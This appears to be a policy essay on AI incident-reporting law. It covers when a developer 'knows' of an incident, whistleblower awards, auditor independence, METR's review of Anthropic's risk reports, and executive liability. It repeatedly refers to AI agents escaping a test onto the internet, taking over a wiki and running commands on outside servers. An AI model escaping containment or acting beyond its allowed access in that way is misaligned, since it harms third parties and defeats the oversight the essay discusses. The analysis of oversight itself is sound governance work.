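- *Any employee.* Under federal health privacy rules, a hospital has discovered a data breach as soon as anyone on its staff knows about it, apart from the person who caused it.

The table applies these rules to the agents' escape onto the internet, assuming that the law made it reportable as a loss of control.

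| Whose knowledge counts | When the company knew | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible individuals | About July 20 | Rewards leaders who don't ask |
| Capable employees | June 27, or late May if the first team should have seen the significance | Disputes over who was capable |
| Combined knowledge | June 27 at the latest | Treats scattered clues as if someone had connected them |
| Any employee | Late May | Penalizes a company when a junior employee misses the point |

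A 72-hour deadline starting on June 27 would have required a report by June 30, about eleven days before agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. A report might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's staff had seen the same evidence and let the test continue. But officials could at least have asked why the agents had internet access.

The capable-employee rule seems best for deciding when the reporting clock starts, with staff who run training, testing or security counted as capable. They should have only one or two days to pass on the news, because AI agents can do a lot of damage in five days. The largest penalties should still require proof that a manager knew the facts or deliberately avoided them. A $210 million fine is meant to deter a decision to conceal, and nobody makes that decision if the news never leaves an engineering team.

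A smaller fine for not having a working channel would be more useful for that kind of failure. OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A law could require every frontier developer to write such rules and record each decision. Under such a law, the record would have had to show who advised letting the test continue on June 27 and why.

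## Raising the chance that concealment is found, and deciding who pays

A record of who let a test continue has little effect if nobody outside the company reads it. Outsiders miss most corporate wrongdoing even in finance, where they have long looked for it.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected. When Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002, its other clients had to hire new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to expose old frauds, because they could still blame Andersen for them. Suppose fraud came to light at 9% of former Andersen clients and 3% of other companies. If the two groups were equally dishonest and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, ordinary scrutiny must catch one fraud in three. The paper's actual estimate was also about a third.

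The true share is lower if the new auditors missed some frauds, and higher if Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, though the researchers found no sign of that in earlier years. Financial fraud leaves traces in accounts that an outsider checks every year, but most of what happens inside an AI laboratory gets no such check. The detection probability of 0.2 in the earlier examples may therefore be too high.

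Doubling the detection probability halves the fine needed to deter concealment, and it lets an existing fine deter the concealment of findings that cost twice as much to report. At a detection probability of 0.2, the EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion can deter the $50 billion developer from hiding a finding that would cost it up to $300 million to report. At 0.4, that limit rises to $600 million. For the $42 million finding, a fine of $1 million a day would become large enough after 105 days instead of 210.

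Several weak sources of detection can add up. If an employee, an auditor and an outside researcher each had an independent 10% chance of exposing a secret, there would be a 27% chance that at least one of them did. The smallest fine that would deter concealment of the $42 million finding would then fall from $420 million with one source to $155 million with all three. The gain is smaller in practice, because auditors often find things only when an employee tells them where to look.

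### What employees risk and what they could earn

Employees are the most obvious source of information about concealment. In a 2010 study of 216 frauds at large American companies, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees revealed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In 82% of the cases where employees gave their names, they said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

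Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to reveal fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the federal government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Many health care frauds qualify because the government pays a large share of medical bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Health care could differ in other ways, but the gap is large.

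Since 2011 the SEC has run a similar program. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the person who sent it receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. By September 2024 the agency had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one person in 2023. It also receives many useless tips. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips it received in the 2024 fiscal year.

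Suppose an engineer at an AI company knows about a hidden test result. She expects that reporting it would cost her $5 million in shares and future pay, and she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that officials will win a case. To offset her expected loss, the award would have to be at least $20 million. A 10% share of a $210 million fine, or $21 million, would be just enough. SB 53 offers no awards, and even a 30% share of its $1 million maximum fine would be worth only $75,000 to her on average. A small fine therefore weakens deterrence both directly and by leaving little money to reward people who could make detection more likely.

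Combining awards with daily fines can reward delay. If the fine is $1 million a day, a 10% award grows by $100,000 for every day the engineer waits to report. The SEC can reduce an award if the person delayed unreasonably, and an AI law should do the same. To avoid drawing people away from internal channels, the SEC also treats someone who tells the company first as having reported on that date, as long as they go to the agency within 120 days. This protection would also suit an AI law, but 120 days is too long when an agent has escaped.

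The SEC's program covers only violations of securities law. An employee could use it if an AI company misled investors about safety, but probably not if the company failed to send California an incident report. Contracts may also discourage employees from reporting. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to awards and get the company's consent before giving federal officials certain information. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

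SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation, but the protection is narrow:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who stumbled on the agents' messages might not qualify, and a contractor would not.
- It covers reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to people in the company who can deal with the problem. It doesn't cover talking to a journalist.
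- The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

The takeover of the German wiki probably met neither part of the last condition. California's general whistleblower law protects far more employees, but only if they suspect that someone has broken a law. Keeping quiet about the wiki may have been legal, so widening the definition of a reportable incident would also widen the protection. SB 53 does require large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

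The draft of the Great American AI Act had a whistleblower section that covered the whole industry and gave employees rights they could not sign away. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, has nothing on whistleblowers. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill would let any member of the public, including an employee, report a critical safety incident confidentially to the Commerce Department. But the Under Secretary would have to review only the reports that came from developers and could ignore the rest, and nothing in the bill would stop a company from firing an employee it identified as the source of a report. Restoring the draft's protections would be one of the cheapest ways to raise the chance that concealment is found.

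### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

An auditor can look for problems that no employee is willing to report. The FRONTIER Act would make every large developer hire a third party each year to check whether the developer follows its own safety framework. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, though the developer could make it read the records on site and restrict its notes. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

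These rules leave the main conflict in place, because the developer would still choose the auditor and could replace it the next year. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, a little over half of it for work other than auditing, so it had a reason to please Enron even without a bonus for a favorable report. The conflict could be worse in AI, since there are so few large developers that losing one as a client might cost an auditor much of its income.

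An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that these auditors found 7% of factories over the legal limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

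A measurement of smoke is easier to repeat than a judgment about an AI company's safety culture. But auditors could also repeat the parts of an AI audit that involve counting, such as how many trials gave dangerous results.

The FRONTIER Act would put its other outside reviewers, the licensed verification organizations for the very largest developers, under more official control. They would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The person in charge would certify that the report omitted nothing material. An organization could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer didn't make. Organizations might respond by listing every weakness they could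 imagine, as patent applicants did with their references.

Developers would also choose and pay these organizations. The bill already has the department collect a fee from large developers to cover registration costs. A similar fee could pay for verification, and the department could then assign the organizations itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, AI companies voluntarily pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company that breaks the pledge does not owe a fine. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the companies will be hiring auditors before some of the standards for the audits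 are settled.

### What outside researchers can see

Outside researchers can sometimes expose a company's secret very cheaply. In 2014 engineers at West Virginia University drove two diesel Volkswagens around with measuring equipment in the back. They found one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen had programmed the cars to run cleanly only during official tests, and the scandal eventually cost it more than $30 billion.

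The engineers could do this because anyone could get a Volkswagen. The outsiders who discovered the wiki incident needed only the site's public edit history, but they could not have read the messages that agents left in OpenAI's internal software service. Outside researchers can therefore raise the chance of detection for released models and for agents that leave traces on the internet, but they can do little to raise it for models that a company uses only in-house.

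Researchers need more than an ordinary account to test even a released model. To check whether it gives dangerous help in four of twenty trials, they need to run many trials without the company blocking them, preferably with the safeguards switched off. They also need to know exactly which version they are testing, or the company can answer that it has since changed the model. Access to the model's reasoning would help them tell deliberate deception from a mistake.

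Researchers also face legal uncertainty. Testing for dangerous behavior can break a developer's terms of service, and the federal law against hacking makes it a crime to use a computer without authorization. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it covers only the search for security flaws. Persuading a chatbot to explain how to culture a virus may not count as finding one. The safe harbor that Brundage and colleagues proposed would cover more of this work, but researchers also need a right to publish, because the public may never learn about results that the developer can veto.

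### METR's review of Anthropic

METR has examined Anthropic's risk reports several times this year, under terms that have changed. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated AI research in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR considered weak evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size and question wording.

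Another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither.

The terms for the next review were better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether the missing material mattered.

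According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed employees about fifteen times. The team saw figures on training and computing power, and test scores for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR did not request or receive access to those models, and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

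The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The analysis gave 1.4 times when it included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

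The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public August report with the private version. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low. It also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

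The factor of two mattered because it was close to Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The next day, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argued from the public evidence that Anthropic had passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review.

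The August wording resembles a half-truth because it was accurate as a central estimate but left out the company's own view that the real figure might be on the other side of the threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered this, so the review made detection more likely.

Readers can't check METR's main conclusion, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

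METR reports that Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential details that might help rivals speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were also commercially sensitive. A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report in November. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, calling the loss of verifiability a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

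The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company.

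Anthropic has a serious reason for keeping the details from rivals. In Ding's model of two laboratories, public warnings can encourage a rival to rush, while confidential ones avoid most of that danger. But the same model supports Byrne, because a report that goes only to officials doesn't help a competitor unless it leaks. If the committee can keep the report secure, the danger of publishing it is a weak reason to withhold it from the committee.

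The FRONTIER Act would largely settle this question for the documents it covers. A developer could redact trade secrets from a published audit report, but it would have to describe and justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. But the bill's clause on audits mentions only giving officials a redacted copy. Congress should clarify which rule applies.

Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. Before the November reports, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke its access at will, and that its social ties to AI companies would disqualify an accountant. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies. It took no payment for the November assessment but received free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a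 job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

METR appears to have reviewed companies independently this year. It found one risk report unconvincing and another too reassuring, and it complained publicly about the redactions. But it also warned that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. The pressure to stay quiet would be strongest when a company had something worse to hide.

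A reviewer with revocable access is also better at checking the records a company provides than at finding what it has left out. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work, before METR had reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny reported this because METR disclosed it, but METR could not make Anthropic continue, whereas an auditor with a legal right to the records could have insisted.

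### When a company's own monitoring raises its fines

Once officials discover a concealed fact, they need to decide whom to penalize. The fines discussed so far all fall on the company. Companies can monitor their staff and systems more cheaply than the state can, and a large fine gives them a reason to do it. But in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen showed that a large fine can also discourage monitoring, because monitoring prevents only some violations and produces evidence of the rest.

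Suppose a developer's teams break its safety rules ten times a year without its leaders' knowledge. Officials discover one violation in five and fine the developer $100 million for each. If the developer installs a monitoring system, its teams become more careful and break the rules only six times a year. The system records all six violations, and officials who later obtain the logs can prove half.

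| | Violations a year | Share that lead to a payment | Payment for each | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10 | 20% | $100 million | $200 million |
| Monitoring, no discount | 6 | 50% | $100 million | $300 million |
| Monitoring, and the developer reports every violation | 6 | 100% | $20 million | $120 million |

Monitoring prevents four violations but adds $100 million to the developer's fines, not counting the price of the monitoring system. Raising the fine makes this worse. At $200 million per violation, monitoring would add $200 million in fines.

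Arlen and Reinier Kraakman argued in 1997 that the solution is to reduce penalties for companies that monitor themselves, report what they find and cooperate. The last row of the table uses the $20 million payment from the earlier discussion of self-reporting. With that payment, monitoring saves the developer $80 million. But this works only if officials base the payment on what the chance of discovery was before the developer installed the system. If they used the new chance of 50%, each confession would cost $50 million, and the total would return to $300 million.

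A developer that monitors its agents learns about more incidents and so could hide more, but it can avoid the concealment penalty completely by reporting them. Officials should therefore reduce the penalty for the underlying violation when a developer has a good monitoring system, but keep the full concealment penalty for anything the system revealed and the developer hid.

### Penalties for executives

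A fine on the company may also fail to deter the person who decides to stay silent. Suppose an executive owns a thousandth of the company's shares and would lose a $5 million bonus if disclosure delayed a launch. The executive's share of a $210 million company fine would be $210,000. If the probability of detection were 0.2, a personal fine would have to be at least $25 million to deter this executive. Few people could pay that, which is the main argument for penalties such as prison or a ban from running a company.

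After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the chief executives and chief financial officers of public companies certify their financial reports, so they can no longer leave the accountants to take the blame. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if they did so willfully.

Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its chief financial officers under Scrushy pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud, and several testified against him. He said they had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. If a certification covers only what an executive knows, a dishonest executive has a reason to avoid written reports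 of bad news, or to avoid hearing it at all.

Sarbanes-Oxley partly addresses this. Executives must also certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention and have recently checked whether those controls work. An executive who never asks can truthfully claim to know nothing, but would find it harder to certify the controls honestly. Many companies responded by having lower-level managers sign similar statements to their superiors, which at least forces someone to ask every quarter.

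American food and drug law goes further and does not require knowledge. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the president of a supermarket chain with 874 stores stood trial because rats had got into a Baltimore warehouse. He had known about similar problems and left them to his staff. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. He was fined $250. Under this responsible-officer doctrine, executives have a defense if they were powerless to prevent the violation.

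The penalties can be much heavier than $250. In 2007 Purdue Frederick, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misbranding the painkiller OxyContin. Three of its executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanors as responsible officers, without admitting that they knew about the false marketing. They paid $34.5 million between them, and the government barred them from doing business with federal health programs for 12 years.

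This doctrine removes the advantage of not knowing. An executive who can go to prison for an escape by AI agents, even if nobody mentioned the warning signs, will want to hear about every one. But the doctrine penalizes the underlying violation, so once the agents have escaped, an executive who reports the incident may be confessing to a crime. In terms of the formula, the doctrine increases the harm that reporting does to the person who decides whether to report.

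Personal liability suits AI better if it applies to the failure to disclose. The FRONTIER Act would make the lead auditor sign the audit report, but it wouldn't require any of the developer's executives to sign transparency or incident reports. A law could require the chief executive to certify that each transparency report and each quarterly summary of internal risks includes every reportable fact known to the staff responsible for training, testing and security. The chief executive would also certify that the company has tested the channel those staff use to report such facts.

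Prosecutors would have to prove that an executive who signed a false certificate knew it was false or deliberately avoided finding out. An executive who merely neglected the channel would face a smaller penalty that requires no proof of intent, such as losing a year's bonus. The company should not be allowed to reimburse that penalty or buy insurance against it. In return, an executive who reported an incident on time should get the same protection as the company against having the report used against them. The AI Incident Reporting Act does not clearly provide this.

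The person who signs the certificate also has to be someone who can delay a launch. If the law let a developer nominate its head of safety to sign it, the chief executive could still decide when to launch while the head of safety bore the risk of prison. Careful people would then be reluctant to take the head of safety job.
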